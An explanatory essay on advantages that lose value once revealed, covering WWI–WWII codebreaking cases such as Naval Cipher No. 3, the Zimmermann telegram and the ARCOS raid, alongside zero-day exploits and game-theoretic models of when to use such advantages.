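# Advantages That Vanish Once Revealed, and the Pressure to Use Them Quickly

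## Which advantages are lost once a rival learns of them?

An advantage is perishable if it loses most of its value once a rival learns of it and adapts. Broken ciphers and undisclosed software flaws are the usual examples. Whether a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can also be perishable is a more recent question. The holder of such an advantage has to decide when and how openly to use it, knowing that any use may be the last.

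In June 1941, during the Battle of the Atlantic, the British introduced Naval Cipher No. 3 for transatlantic messages, including the orders that routed merchant convoys. The German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading 80 per cent of the messages by December 1942, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. An added British precaution shut the Germans out that winter, but they regained access and sometimes read a convoy's orders ten to twenty hours before the ships carried them out. German headquarters could then place groups of submarines across the convoy's path.

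The orders to those submarines eventually revealed the advantage. The Allies were reading German naval messages too, and in the middle of May 1943 American analysts found three that repeated information from Allied dispatches. According to a US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, the analysts obtained the convoy files, identified the dispatches that the Germans had read, and convinced the naval command that the cipher was compromised. On 10 June the Allies replaced it with Naval Cipher No. 5.

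A German report of 5 January 1944, translated in TICOM's *Translation of Cryptanalytic Reports by OKM 4/SKL III on British Naval Systems* (1945), gives the same date for the change. TICOM was an Allied team that collected enemy codebreaking records. In the report, the German codebreakers admitted that despite great efforts they could not get back into the system during 1943, but according to the American history they were reading the new cipher by October. The German report is probably more reliable here, because its writers were admitting a failure. The Americans inferred German success from U-boat orders, and the Germans had other ways of learning about convoys, including a merchant-shipping system that the same report describes as quick to break.

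### Terms

Christensen (2005), in *Codes and Nomenclators*, distinguishes a cipher, which replaces letters or strings of letters, from a code, which replaces whole words or phrases with codewords or numbers listed in a code book. According to the papers of the American cryptologist William Friedman, released by the US National Security Agency, a cipher combines a constant general system with a key that users can vary. Despite its name, Naval Cipher No. 3 used both methods. The sender looked up each word or phrase in a code book, then disguised the resulting numbers with a second set of tables.

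A new codebook sets codebreakers back more than a new set of the tables used to disguise messages. When the Germans had the book, they could usually read parts of a message once they had three messages disguised with the same stretch of table. A new book meant five to seven months of work before they made good progress, by the American estimate. The German report gives seven months for a related British system, with as many people working on it as the section could find. The change of 10 June replaced the book. Such a loss need not be permanent, but it can last for months, which is a long time in a war at sea.

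A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists. Some official usage also applies the term to hardware, as in the glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards institute. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. Someone who knows of a flaw may not yet have an exploit for it, but developing one can be quick. Federal Times reported a median of 22 days in a collection of more than 200 flaws studied by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

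A software patch removes a vulnerability only for those who install it, so some exploits keep working long after the flaw is publicly known. In their 2014 analysis, *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev gave the example of Chinese military espionage against foreign companies. Vigilant targets often discovered the espionage, but it could continue because many others had not kept up with patches for known flaws.

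The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long use the term clandestine capability for any military or intelligence capability that works only while it is secret. Their *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) cites alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. North Korea could repair the weaknesses these techniques relied on if it learned what they were. Perishable advantage is a wider term that also covers advantages that were never secret. A country that dominates the supply of a vital material may hold its position openly for years, and lose it only when customers see the danger and look for other suppliers.

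### Four ways to lose it

An advantage of this kind can end because using it reveals it, because someone discloses or leaks it, because the rival or a third party finds the weakness independently, or because the rival changes its system for unrelated reasons.

Using an advantage often exposes it only slowly. The Americans first had definite fears about Naval Cipher No. 3 in February 1943, when German headquarters rearranged several groups of U-boats within half an hour and then attacked convoy ON 166 with great success. Proof took another three months, and the Germans lost their advantage within weeks of it. Proof was hard to find because a U-boat command expects convoys anyway, and it could have learned of them from agents, aircraft, prisoners or the convoys' own careless use of radio. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* explains that only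 an elementary mistake by the enemy, such as quoting a detail traceable to a single dispatch, proves that a cipher is being read, and that without proof a navy is reluctant to change a major cipher. The British had recorded suspicious cases before May 1943, but nobody had acted on them. The analysts who might have found proof sooner did not receive the dispatches that routed the convoys, so they could not compare them with the German orders.

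Leaks and spies can destroy an advantage however carefully its owner uses it. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would respond, for instance by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets about the tracking. According to Green and Long, the Soviets responded as feared, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the capability. In software, the best-known leak came from the Shadow Brokers, a group that released a set of the NSA's secret attack tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). The owner of such a tool can also end the secret on purpose by telling the software's maker about the flaw it exploits.

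The effect of rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by a second party, depends largely on who that party is. The RAND researcher Lillian Ablon divides those who search for flaws into a government with its contractors, that government's adversaries, and a public group that includes software makers and people who hunt flaws for rewards. If someone in the public group finds the flaw, the maker can patch it, and everyone who held it loses the advantage. If an adversary finds it and keeps quiet, the first owner's exploit still works and he may notice nothing, but the adversary can now use the flaw to attack his computers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon calls the overlap between the secret collections of opposing sides a big unknown. An owner therefore cannot conclude that he alone has an exploit because it still works.

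Finally, an advantage can disappear without anyone intending it. The Intercept (2017), reporting on the same RAND study, noted that some makers unknowingly removed security flaws when they upgraded their code. General defences have a similar effect. Those that software makers introduced around 2007 changed which types of memory error the exploit writers in RAND's sample could use.

Codebreakers had the same problem. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had been relying on U-boats' weather reports to break Shark, the U-boats' version of the Enigma machine cipher. In March 1943 the German navy changed the codebook used to condense those reports, and Bletchley Park could no longer read Shark. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* describes how the codebreakers looked for another way in through the 22-character signals that U-boats sent on sighting a target. The German navy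 had replaced the weather codebook before, so the change looks routine, though the Germans may also have had security in mind.

Keeping an advantage unused only prevents rivals from learning of it through its use. A spy, a rival researcher or a software update can still end it, and the owner has little control over any of them.

### Advantages that survive exposure

Most military power is not lost just because a rival learns of it. As Green and Long point out, a new tank or missile still works once the opponent knows about it. The opponent may respond by building better armour or more missiles of his own.

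Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of an advantage that survives disclosure, because they deter only a rival who knows about them. Green and Long illustrate this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons, but has not yet told anyone. The machine cannot deter an attacker who has never heard of it. The Soviets could have announced it without weakening it, because it did not depend on secrecy to work. By contrast, if the owner of a clandestine capability demonstrates it, the rival can develop a countermeasure, and if the owner merely claims to have it, the rival will probably not believe him.

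The contrast applies to a nuclear arsenal as a whole, but not to every part of it. A missile submarine deters because the rival knows it exists but not where it is. The American ability to find Soviet submarines was a perishable advantage against a kind of weapon that keeps its value when its existence is revealed.

How perishable an advantage is also varies, depending largely on how quickly and cheaply the rival can respond. In 1943 the Allies needed less than a month to replace a cipher once they had proof that it was compromised. Building quieter submarines takes much longer. Some security flaws are never fixed because the product's maker no longer issues updates. RAND's researchers labelled these flaws "immortal", since they still work for as long as people run the product, even if everyone knows about them. Ablon recommends that attackers consider using them, and regards a simple division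 of flaws into living and dead as misleading.

### Hoarding, early use and concealment

The owner of a perishable advantage may be tempted to hoard it, to use it early, or to use it and hide the use.

Hoarding an advantage saves it for a day when it matters more, at the risk that it will expire unused. Hoarding a software flaw also puts other people at risk. Governments, companies and private citizens on both sides of a rivalry run much the same programs, so a state that keeps a flaw secret in order to spy through it leaves its own citizens exposed. The Intercept described the concern that foreign state hackers and criminals may discover the same flaw while the government keeps it secret. By contrast, a codebreaker who stays silent about a weakness in an enemy cipher normally endangers nobody at home.

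Experts disagree about how much the public loses from such hoarding. Ablon sets out two arguments for keeping a flaw secret. If software contains a great many flaws, repairing one adds little protection, and if flaws are hard to find, few others will discover this one. Ablon also gives the opposing view that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much risk. The first argument is harder for supporters of disclosure to answer, because it would hold even if rediscovery were common. It is weaker when an adversary has already found the flaw, since a patch would then block an attack the adversary could carry out. The US government uses its vulnerabilities equities process (VEP) to weigh these considerations and decide whether to disclose a vulnerability it knows of.

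Using an advantage early avoids the risk that it will expire, but may waste it on something minor. Axelrod and Iliev give an example from trade. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of rare earths, materials that makers of cars and electronics need. Two weeks after the collision it halted its exports of them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China to avoid facing the same threat again.

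Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a dispute with much higher stakes. Until the cutoff, other countries were content to close their own mines and buy the cheaper Chinese supply, so the advantage would probably have lasted for years. They concede that second-guessing a nation's choice is always problematic, and they published little more than three years after the event, too early to tell whether China had lost this means of pressure for good. Still, the cutoff put every importer on guard, and the release of one fishing captain was a small gain in exchange.

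The owner of an advantage can use it and keep it secret only by giving up some of its benefit. U-boat headquarters could have protected its source by sending vaguer orders, arranging for an aircraft to "find" the convoy first, or letting some convoys go, but each precaution would have meant sinking fewer ships. The Allies faced the same choice with Ultra, their intelligence from breaking high-grade enemy ciphers, especially German Enigma.

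Concealing a capability also gives up political gains. An enemy that does not know its submarines can be found or its missiles disabled has no reason to act more cautiously, and allies that do not know this are not reassured. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2019) describes this as a trade-off that states face throughout long peacetime rivalries. They can signal a secret capability to gain political advantage, or hide it to keep it effective in war.

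## When is the best moment to use an advantage that use may destroy?

Axelrod and Iliev built a mathematical model for weighing the risk of wasting an advantage on a minor dispute against the risk that it will expire unused. They had cyber weapons and espionage tools in mind, but the model applies to any advantage that may not survive being used.

### The model

The model divides time into periods, such as years. In each period the owner has an opportunity to use the advantage, and the stakes, s, are what he would gain by using it. He knows the present stakes, but for future periods he knows only how likely each level of stakes is.

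Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused advantage still works in the next period. Stealth, S, is the probability that it still works in the next period if its owner uses it now. S is normally lower than P because use adds a risk of exposure. A discount factor, w, accounts for later gains being worth less than immediate ones. Axelrod and Iliev set w at 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

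The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the advantage whenever the stakes reach T, but otherwise waits. The higher the threshold, the less often he acts and the more he gains on average when he does. Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G(T) is the average gain when they do, and V is the total value of the advantage to its owner, now and later.

If the owner acts, he gains G(T) and has a chance S of still holding an advantage worth V in the next period. If he waits, he gains nothing yet, but his chance of still holding it is P. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

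V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V stands on both sides because an advantage that survives is worth as much next year as it is now. Moving every term with V to the left and dividing gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. The equation also implies a rule for a single decision, although Axelrod and Iliev do not write it out. Acting now brings s + wSV and waiting brings wPV, so the owner should act when s is at least w(P − S)V. That quantity is the expected loss from using the advantage, which is the added risk of losing it multiplied by its discounted future value.

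### Persistence favours waiting and stealth favours acting

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using the advantage halves its chance of survival (S = P/2).

Suppose that P is 1.0, S is 0.5 and the owner waits for a 4 or better. He acts in half of all years and gains 5 on average when he does, so the top of the fraction is 2.5. The bottom is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.325, which gives a value of 7.69. The table shows their results for other thresholds and levels of persistence, with the best value in each column in bold.

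| Threshold T | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | 4.52 | 5.88 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | **4.52** | 6.32 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4.29 | **6.52** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 3.77 | 6.37 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.93 | 5.64 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.70 | 3.88 | 5.71 |

When P is 1.0, the price of use is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5. A roll of 3 does not cover it and a roll of 4 does. When P is 0.9, the best threshold falls to 3. When P is 0.1, the owner should act at once whatever the stakes, since the advantage will probably be gone next year even if he leaves it alone. (At P = 0.5 the first two thresholds differ only in the third decimal place.)

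Stealth has the opposite effect. Axelrod and Iliev hold P at 0.8 and raise S in steps from 0.1 to 0.8. The best threshold is 3 while S is 0.4 or less, then falls to 2, and is 1 once S reaches 0.7. At S = 0.8, S equals P, so using the advantage adds no risk and the owner has no reason to hold back. Persistence and stealth both make an advantage more valuable, but persistence is a reason to save it, while stealth is a reason to use it freely.

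Axelrod and Iliev thought that China cut off rare-earth exports too early, because its control over them combined high persistence with low stealth. Their model fits their other cases less well. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Such low stealth ought to favour patience. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to high stakes, because Iran presumably felt that it had to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. China's everyday espionage took place when little was at stake, which they explain by supposing that the Chinese expected either low persistence or high stealth against careless targets. Nobody measured the stakes independently in either case, and almost any timing can look rational if stakes, stealth and persistence can all be adjusted after the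 event, so the cases illustrate the model but hardly test it.

### Why rare, very high stakes reward patience

A die models international politics poorly because the most important events there matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev therefore suggest changing the six payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They say this raises the best threshold but give no table. The values below are new calculations using their formula, again with w = 0.9 and S = P/2.

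| Threshold T | P = 0.5 | P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55 | 19.09 |
| 2 | 14.01 | 21.75 |
| 4 | **14.29** | 25.00 |
| 8 | 14.09 | 28.72 |
| 16 | 12.80 | **32.00** |
| 32 | 9.08 | 30.48 |

With P at 1.0, the owner should now wait for a 16, the fifth of the six levels, whereas with the ordinary die he should act on the fourth. With P at 0.5, he should act on the third level instead of the second. The possibility of a 32 makes the advantage worth much more, so he gives up more value by using it. At P = 1.0 he gives up 0.9 × 0.5 × 32, or 14.4, so he should not use it even for an 8.

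Waiting for high stakes wastes some advantages. If P is 0.9, the best threshold is still 16, and stakes that high come up in only one year out of three, so one advantage in six expires unused. Its owner has still followed the best available policy, so an advantage that expires unused does not show that waiting was a mistake.

When the stakes never vary, waiting has no benefit. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details and can expect much the same payoff at any time. Their best strategy is to use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as it works.

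A government that judges its own weaknesses by the attacks it suffers in quiet years will underestimate them, because a patient enemy may be saving its best exploits for a crisis.

### Double agents and the origin of the model

The idea is older than cyber weapons. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers several ways to surprise an opponent, including cracked codes, spies, new weapons and double agents. A double agent is a spy whom the enemy trusts but who works for the other side. His handlers can use him to pass on one major lie, which will probably expose him when events prove it false. They would like to save the lie for a decisive battle, but the enemy may discover the agent first. Axelrod's account of British practice in the Second World War draws on J. C. Masterman's *The Double-Cross System*.

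The 1979 article also has a dice game, with different rules, in which the player must pay to keep his position while waiting for a good roll. On average, waiting for a 3 or better is worth $8.25, and waiting for a 6 loses $3. The later formula doesn't include this upkeep cost, so owners who have to pay agents or codebreaking staff would do better with a somewhat lower threshold than it gives.

Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is the best policy in this type of model, though not in a broader class of models. He also explained that the stakes depend on what the advantage can do, not just on how important the event is. A means of surprise that involves tanks is of little use in a battle fought mainly in the air. He credited William Harris with the point that, if an advantage carries a risk of being lost each year, an owner who expects a long peace has more reason to use it before the next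 war, because important events will be so far apart. The owner might use it, for example, to influence what the other side spends on defence.

### Error about S and P

To apply the model, an owner has to estimate stealth and persistence. As a benchmark for stealth, Axelrod and Iliev use the average duration of a zero-day attack, 312 days. For persistence (P), they note that other researchers seldom rediscovered known browser flaws, which suggests a value close to 1.0. That is probably too high for most purposes, because P also has to account for leaks, spies and routine upgrades.

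Neither number depends on the exploit alone. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that how long a cyber weapon lasts depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on its technical features. A target has to detect an attack, find the flaw and produce a patch before the exploit stops working, and *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the attacker can strike again in the meantime. The attacker can also lengthen this interval by disguising the weapon. Even once a patch exists, many users are slow to install it. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of published flaws remained unpatched after a month. An exploit with almost no stealth against a vigilant ministry can therefore have a good deal against a careless company.

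With the ordinary die, an owner who misjudges P loses surprisingly little unless he is grossly overconfident. If P is 0.9 but he believes it is 0.5, he will choose a threshold of 2 instead of 3 and lose about 3 per cent of the value. If he believes P is 1.0 when it is 0.1, he will wait for a 4 and lose more than a quarter. When the stakes are skewed, acting too hastily can also lose him a lot. If P is 1.0 but he believes it is 0.5, he will act on a 4 when he should wait for a 16, and lose 22 per cent.

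Persistence can also change while the owner waits. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in zero-day exploits to lower it, because more people would be searching for flaws and rediscovering them. Owners would then act sooner and on lower stakes, and the price of each exploit would fall. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) says that AI tools have since made the search accessible to many more people, while human developers struggle to check and repair what the tools find. This makes the effect on persistence less clear, because more searchers will rediscover a flaw sooner, but a backlog of repairs lets an exploit keep working after they do.

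### Losses that come later

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that stakes are too vague to measure, since people in a polarised political environment consider every situation high-stakes. They also object that the model leaves out the harm an owner suffers when a long-running operation is exposed, as when Germany learned of the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. This second criticism is only partly fair, because Axelrod and Iliev meant G(T) to include losses as well as gains. Their formula can handle retaliation of a fixed size. For example, if every use lost the owner 2 points, the best threshold on the ordinary die at P = 1.0 would rise from 4 to 5. But the formula does not account for losses that build up over time.

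Paulson and Griffin drop the stakes and the threshold, and look directly for the best time, τ, to deploy a weapon. Its value is:

V(τ) = (Pw)^τ × G(τ) + Σ w^t × [S^(t−τ) × G(t) + (1 − S^(t−τ)) × L(t)], summed over all t after τ

G(t) is the expected gain in period t, and L(t), a negative number, is the expected loss. Once deployed, the weapon brings gains while it stays hidden, which becomes less likely each period, and losses once it fails. If gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, waiting brings no better opportunity. Paulson and Griffin prove that the owner should then deploy at once if the total is positive, and otherwise never.

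The formula mistakenly multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the weapon has survived until deployment, so it counts all later gains and losses in full even if the weapon expired before then. Correcting this doesn't change the now-or-never rule, but it could change the simulations that Paulson and Griffin built on the same formula.

In those simulations, the gain follows a random walk, rising or falling by a fixed step in each period. Over 10,000 runs of ten periods, the best time to deploy was usually the last period when the step was 5 and near the start when it was 50. The researchers conclude that uncertainty about future gains can explain early use. However, they picked the best period of each run after seeing the whole run, whereas an owner must decide without knowing later gains.

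The more useful contrast with Axelrod and Iliev is in how the stakes change over time. If the stakes behave like rolls of a die, a low roll will probably be followed by a higher one, so it makes sense to wait. In an even random walk, today's gain is the best forecast of tomorrow's, and waiting only adds risk. An owner therefore has to judge whether a year of low stakes is chance or the start of a long period of them. Paulson and Griffin agree that China should have waited in the rare-earth case, but that conclusion follows largely from their assumption that the gain had an 80 per cent chance of rising in each period.

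### A rival with the same exploit

All of these models have a single decision-maker. The target may discover or repair something, but only by chance, with probabilities that don't respond to events. A real opponent who expects his enemy to save exploits for a crisis can change his ciphers or update his software just before a major operation. Persistence would then be lowest when the stakes are highest, and an owner who waited for high stakes would do worse than the formula predicts.

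*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a zero-sum game in which two players compete over one software flaw for many rounds. Either player may discover the flaw in any round, and neither knows whether the other already has. A player who knows of the flaw can attack, keep it for later, or disclose it along with a patch.

Attacking and disclosing both give away information. The target of an attack may detect the exploit, copy it and use it against the attacker, which Bao and colleagues call ricochet. A skilled reader can locate the flaw from a patch, build an exploit and use it on machines that don't yet have the patch. Bao and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would do better by changing only his own.

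In one example, the first player gains 1 point from each round of attack and his rival gains 20. The rival also has a 90 per cent chance of copying any attack he suffers. The first player's only strength is that he patches faster. His best strategy is to disclose the flaw, repair his own machines, and attack two rounds later while the rival is still partly exposed.

In another example by Bao and colleagues, both players disclose the flaw and neither attacks. In an earlier model by Moore and colleagues, which allowed only one move, whoever finds a flaw first should always attack. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to copy from their example, both players attacked as soon as they could, and when they slowed one player's patching instead, the other attacked him.

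Copying makes using an advantage riskier than Axelrod and Iliev's formula allows for, since the owner may both lose the advantage and give it to his rival. Waiting is also more dangerous than one would judge from P alone, which excludes the harm a rival can do if he quietly finds the same flaw. A shorter game encourages earlier use. When Bao and colleagues cut the first example to two rounds, the first player attacked in the second round instead of the third.

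The model also has gaps. Each player knows how skilled the other is, whereas rival intelligence services do not. In both examples, the gain from an attack is the same in every round, so the players have no reason to save an exploit for a time when it would be worth more. Bao and colleagues also tried their method on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They recalculated the score of the third-placed team, which had attacked and patched immediately, and found that better timing would have lifted it to second. But they assumed that the other teams would have played exactly as before, even though they had built the model to account for rivals who react.

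## What did codebreakers lose by publicity between 1917 and 1942?

In governments, the person who gains by using an advantage is rarely the one who suffers if it is lost, unlike the single owner in the models above. Most of the people who publicised codebreaking secrets between 1917 and 1942 were politicians, writers or journalists, who did not have to break the next cipher themselves.

### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

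In January 1917 Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which would probably bring the United States into the First World War. If that happened, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, wanted Mexico to join Germany and reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the proposal to the German embassy in Washington, which was to pass it on to Mexico City. Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable at the start of the war, so his ministry gave the coded message to the American embassy in Berlin, which forwarded it without knowing what it contained.

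The American cables ran through London, where Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking centre, was reading them. Britain now had a message that might bring America into the war, but could not explain how it had obtained it. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the American journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes the difficulties. An explanation would reveal to both the Germans and the Americans that Britain was reading their codes. Room 40 had also not fully solved the message, because Berlin had used a fairly new code, number 0075.

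Room 40's chief, Captain Reginald Hall, solved all these problems by obtaining a second copy. The German mission in Mexico did not have code 0075, so the Washington embassy had re-encoded the message in an older code, 13040, and sent it on by commercial telegraph. A contact of Hall's in the Mexico City telegraph office supplied that version. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, British intelligence bribed this employee and was prepared to "sacrifice" the older code. Room 40 had already recovered most of 13040 and could now fill the gaps in the text. The second copy also had a new date and heading from Washington, so if it became public, the Germans would suspect a theft in Mexico.

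Britain held the Zimmermann telegram for more than two weeks, hoping the United States would go to war without it, then gave it to the American ambassador on 22 February. American newspapers printed it on 1 March. To prove it was genuine, American officials found the German embassy's coded message in Western Union's files and sent it to London, where an American embassy official deciphered it with keys from Room 40. President Wilson could then truthfully say his own people had obtained and deciphered the telegram. Zimmermann soon admitted that he had written it.

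The German government's report on the leak, dated 4 April 1917 and translated in the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article, shows how well the deception worked. The investigators asked whether the Americans had code 0075, had code 13040, or had received the text from a traitor. They rejected 0075 because the published telegram was dated 19 January, when Washington forwarded it, instead of Berlin's date of 16 January. They knew some missions had used 13040 for about ten years, and that an enemy with enough messages could work out much of such a code. But they thought a text reconstructed this way would have gaps, especially in a name like Arizona, which took four code groups, and the published text had no gaps.

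The investigators also considered whether someone had photographed the codebook. The code cabinet in Washington had a worn lock, and nobody had changed its combination since 1902. But they reasoned that if the Americans had the book, Washington would have published the telegram's serial numbers and signature to prove it was genuine. They concluded that treason was the most likely explanation. The American secretary of state, Robert Lansing, had encouraged this belief by telling the Senate that he could not reveal the source without putting lives at risk.

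Hall's cover story did not work quite as he intended. The Germans looked for their traitor mainly in Washington, because a second, more urgent telegram to Mexico had not leaked. This made no difference to Room 40, because the Germans had no reason to replace their codes as long as they were looking for a traitor. The Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, a review of Thomas Boghardt's history of the affair, accuses Zimmermann of blaming his embassy staff to avoid admitting an obvious security failure, and says the Germans never closed the leak as a result.

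German officials may simply have trusted their best ciphers too much. In a German document translated in papers released by the NSA, the writer claims that even the cleverest specialists cannot decipher telegrams in the Foreign Office's secret ciphers, and that only betrayal could expose them. The writer did know that an enemy was reading some of Germany's older ciphers, and describes using one to send bogus telegrams to Spain.

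Historians disagree about how much Britain gained from the disclosure. The *Cryptologic Quarterly* article credits it with changing American opinion so much that war followed within five weeks, though it accepts that the United States would very probably have joined the war eventually. Boghardt, according to another review of his book, *The Zimmermann Telegram* (Ehrman, 2013), found that the uproar in the press was short and changed few minds. Submarine warfare was the main issue that March and the reason Wilson asked for a declaration of war.

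Britain's intelligence losses were small, at least during the war. The Americans did not realise until the 1930s that Britain had been reading their cables, so Hall's second secret lasted even longer than the first. In an internal study of Room 40, the NSA (1960) notes that the German delegation arrived at the Paris Peace Conference with new ciphers that the British could not break. Publication of the telegram may have contributed to that change, but Germany had just lost a war and would have had other reasons to replace its codes.

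### The Room 40 revelations, 1923

After the war the British government closed Room 40 and sealed its records, but the men who had directed the naval war wanted to defend their decisions. Winston Churchill, who had been the minister in charge of the navy in 1914, described in *The World Crisis* (1923) how the Russians had recovered a German naval codebook from the wrecked cruiser *Magdeburg* and passed it to Britain. A volume of the official history, *Naval Operations*, published the same year, also referred to the navy's use of intercepted German messages. The books exposed no current operation, but the German navy learned from both that Britain had been reading its signals for much of the war.

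Within three years, by 1926, the German navy was using its own version of Enigma, a machine that changes its electrical wiring path with every letter typed. An enemy who captures a codebook can use it until it is replaced, but a captured Enigma is of limited value without the settings, which operators change regularly. Enigma's inventor, Arthur Scherbius, had offered the navy a cipher machine in 1918. The navy thought well of it but did not think it had enough message traffic to justify buying it.

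The British books probably hastened the navy's change of mind about Enigma, but the navy had other good reasons for it. Enigma had become a commercial product by 1923, so the navy could buy a finished machine instead of an inventor's proposal. It also already had grounds to suspect that the enemy had captured some of its wartime codebooks. Many histories conclude from the change of mind that the books mattered, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

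Sir Alfred Ewing, the first head of Room 40, described its work in a public lecture in Edinburgh on 13 December 1927. In lecture notes released by the NSA, Friedman calls this the first detailed statement of what Room 40 did, though he notes earlier hints. The German navy had already acted by then, and if Friedman is right, it did so on comparatively brief disclosures.

Churchill wanted to defend his reputation and sell his book, but the publicity hurt codebreakers, who later faced a much harder cipher, Enigma. It could still be broken. Polish mathematicians began reading German army Enigma messages in December 1932, and the Allies read the naval version for long periods during the Second World War, taking great care to hide that they could.

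### ARCOS and the Soviet telegrams, 1927

On 12 May 1927, British police raided the London offices of ARCOS, the company that handled Soviet trade with Britain. They were looking for a secret military document that the government believed Soviet agents had obtained, but they did not find it. Ministers had hoped the raid would justify breaking off relations with Moscow. Without the document, they turned to a better source, decrypted Soviet telegrams.

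The Government Code and Cypher School, Room 40's peacetime successor, had been reading telegrams between Moscow and its mission in London. On 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read extracts to the House of Commons. Other ministers quoted more in the debate that followed, and the government published a selection. Britain then broke off diplomatic relations.

Moscow knew the source because the telegrams were its own. It moved its diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, and the British codebreakers lost the ability to read it for years. Alastair Denniston, who headed the school, later blamed the government for compromising the school's work.

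A one-time pad is a set of pages of random digits that only the sender and the receiver have. The sender turns his message into digits, usually with a codebook, then adds the pad's digits to them one by one, dropping any tens. If the message contains the group 48217 and the pad digits are 93506, he sends 31713. The receiver subtracts the same pad digits to recover the message. Both then destroy the page.

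An eavesdropper who intercepts 31713 could try every possible pad group and still not learn what the message says. The pad group 93506 gives 48217, and 20602 gives 11111. Each of the 100,000 possible pad groups gives a different message group, and because the pad is random, every pad group is equally likely. He could not identify the right one with any amount of computing power. He learns only that someone sent a message of a certain length.

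This protection requires truly random digits, at least as many as the message has, and no reuse. If a clerk uses the same page for two messages, an eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted text from the other. The pad digits cancel, leaving the difference between the two messages, and he can try likely words or code groups until both messages make sense. Naval Cipher No. 3 was much weaker than a pad because its senders shared the same stretches of table.

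One-time pads are laborious to make and deliver, which limits how many messages a government can protect with them. During the Second World War, Soviet printers duplicated some pages, so pages meant to be used once were used again. American codebreakers began working on the affected messages in 1943, in a project later called Venona. They eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages, which revealed Soviet spies in Britain and in the American atomic bomb project.

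Of the five cases, ARCOS is the clearest example of a disclosure that caused a lasting loss. The prime minister read Soviet telegrams aloud in a speech, which made a cover story impossible, and Moscow adopted one-time pads soon afterwards. However, most of the testimony about why Moscow switched comes from the British side, and Moscow might have adopted pads a little later anyway, since other governments already knew the method.

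British ministers had revealed intercepted messages before 1927. In 1920 the government gave newspapers decrypted messages about Soviet money for the *Daily Herald*, a left-wing paper, and in 1923 the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, quoted intercepted telegrams in a protest to Moscow. The Soviets changed their ciphers both times, but the codebreakers broke the new ones, so ministers could easily have concluded that publicity caused only temporary trouble. The loss was greater in 1927 because the replacement ciphers were better. Even so, during the 1930s the British read Moscow's radio messages to and from foreign communist parties, as these messages were less well protected.

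### Yardley and the Japanese ciphers, 1931

Herbert Yardley ran the Black Chamber, the first American peacetime codebreaking organisation. Its greatest success was against Japanese diplomatic codes during the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, which set limits on the great powers' battleships. Japan publicly demanded seven tons for every ten the United States had. Yardley's staff read instructions showing that Tokyo would settle for six, and the American negotiators held out until it did.

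The State Department withdrew its money in 1929 and the Black Chamber closed. Yardley was out of work as the Depression began, and in 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which printed some of the messages and explained how his staff had broken the codes. The book sold well in America and Japan. It embarrassed the Japanese Foreign Ministry, whose critics at home could now see how its negotiators had lost the argument. In 1933 Congress made it a crime to publish material obtained from foreign diplomatic codes.

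At about the time the book came out, Japan began to encrypt diplomatic messages with a machine that American codebreakers called Red. In 1939 Japan introduced Purple, which was harder to break. Some reviewers of Yardley's career have suggested that he badly hurt the United States in the Pacific War by prompting such improvements.

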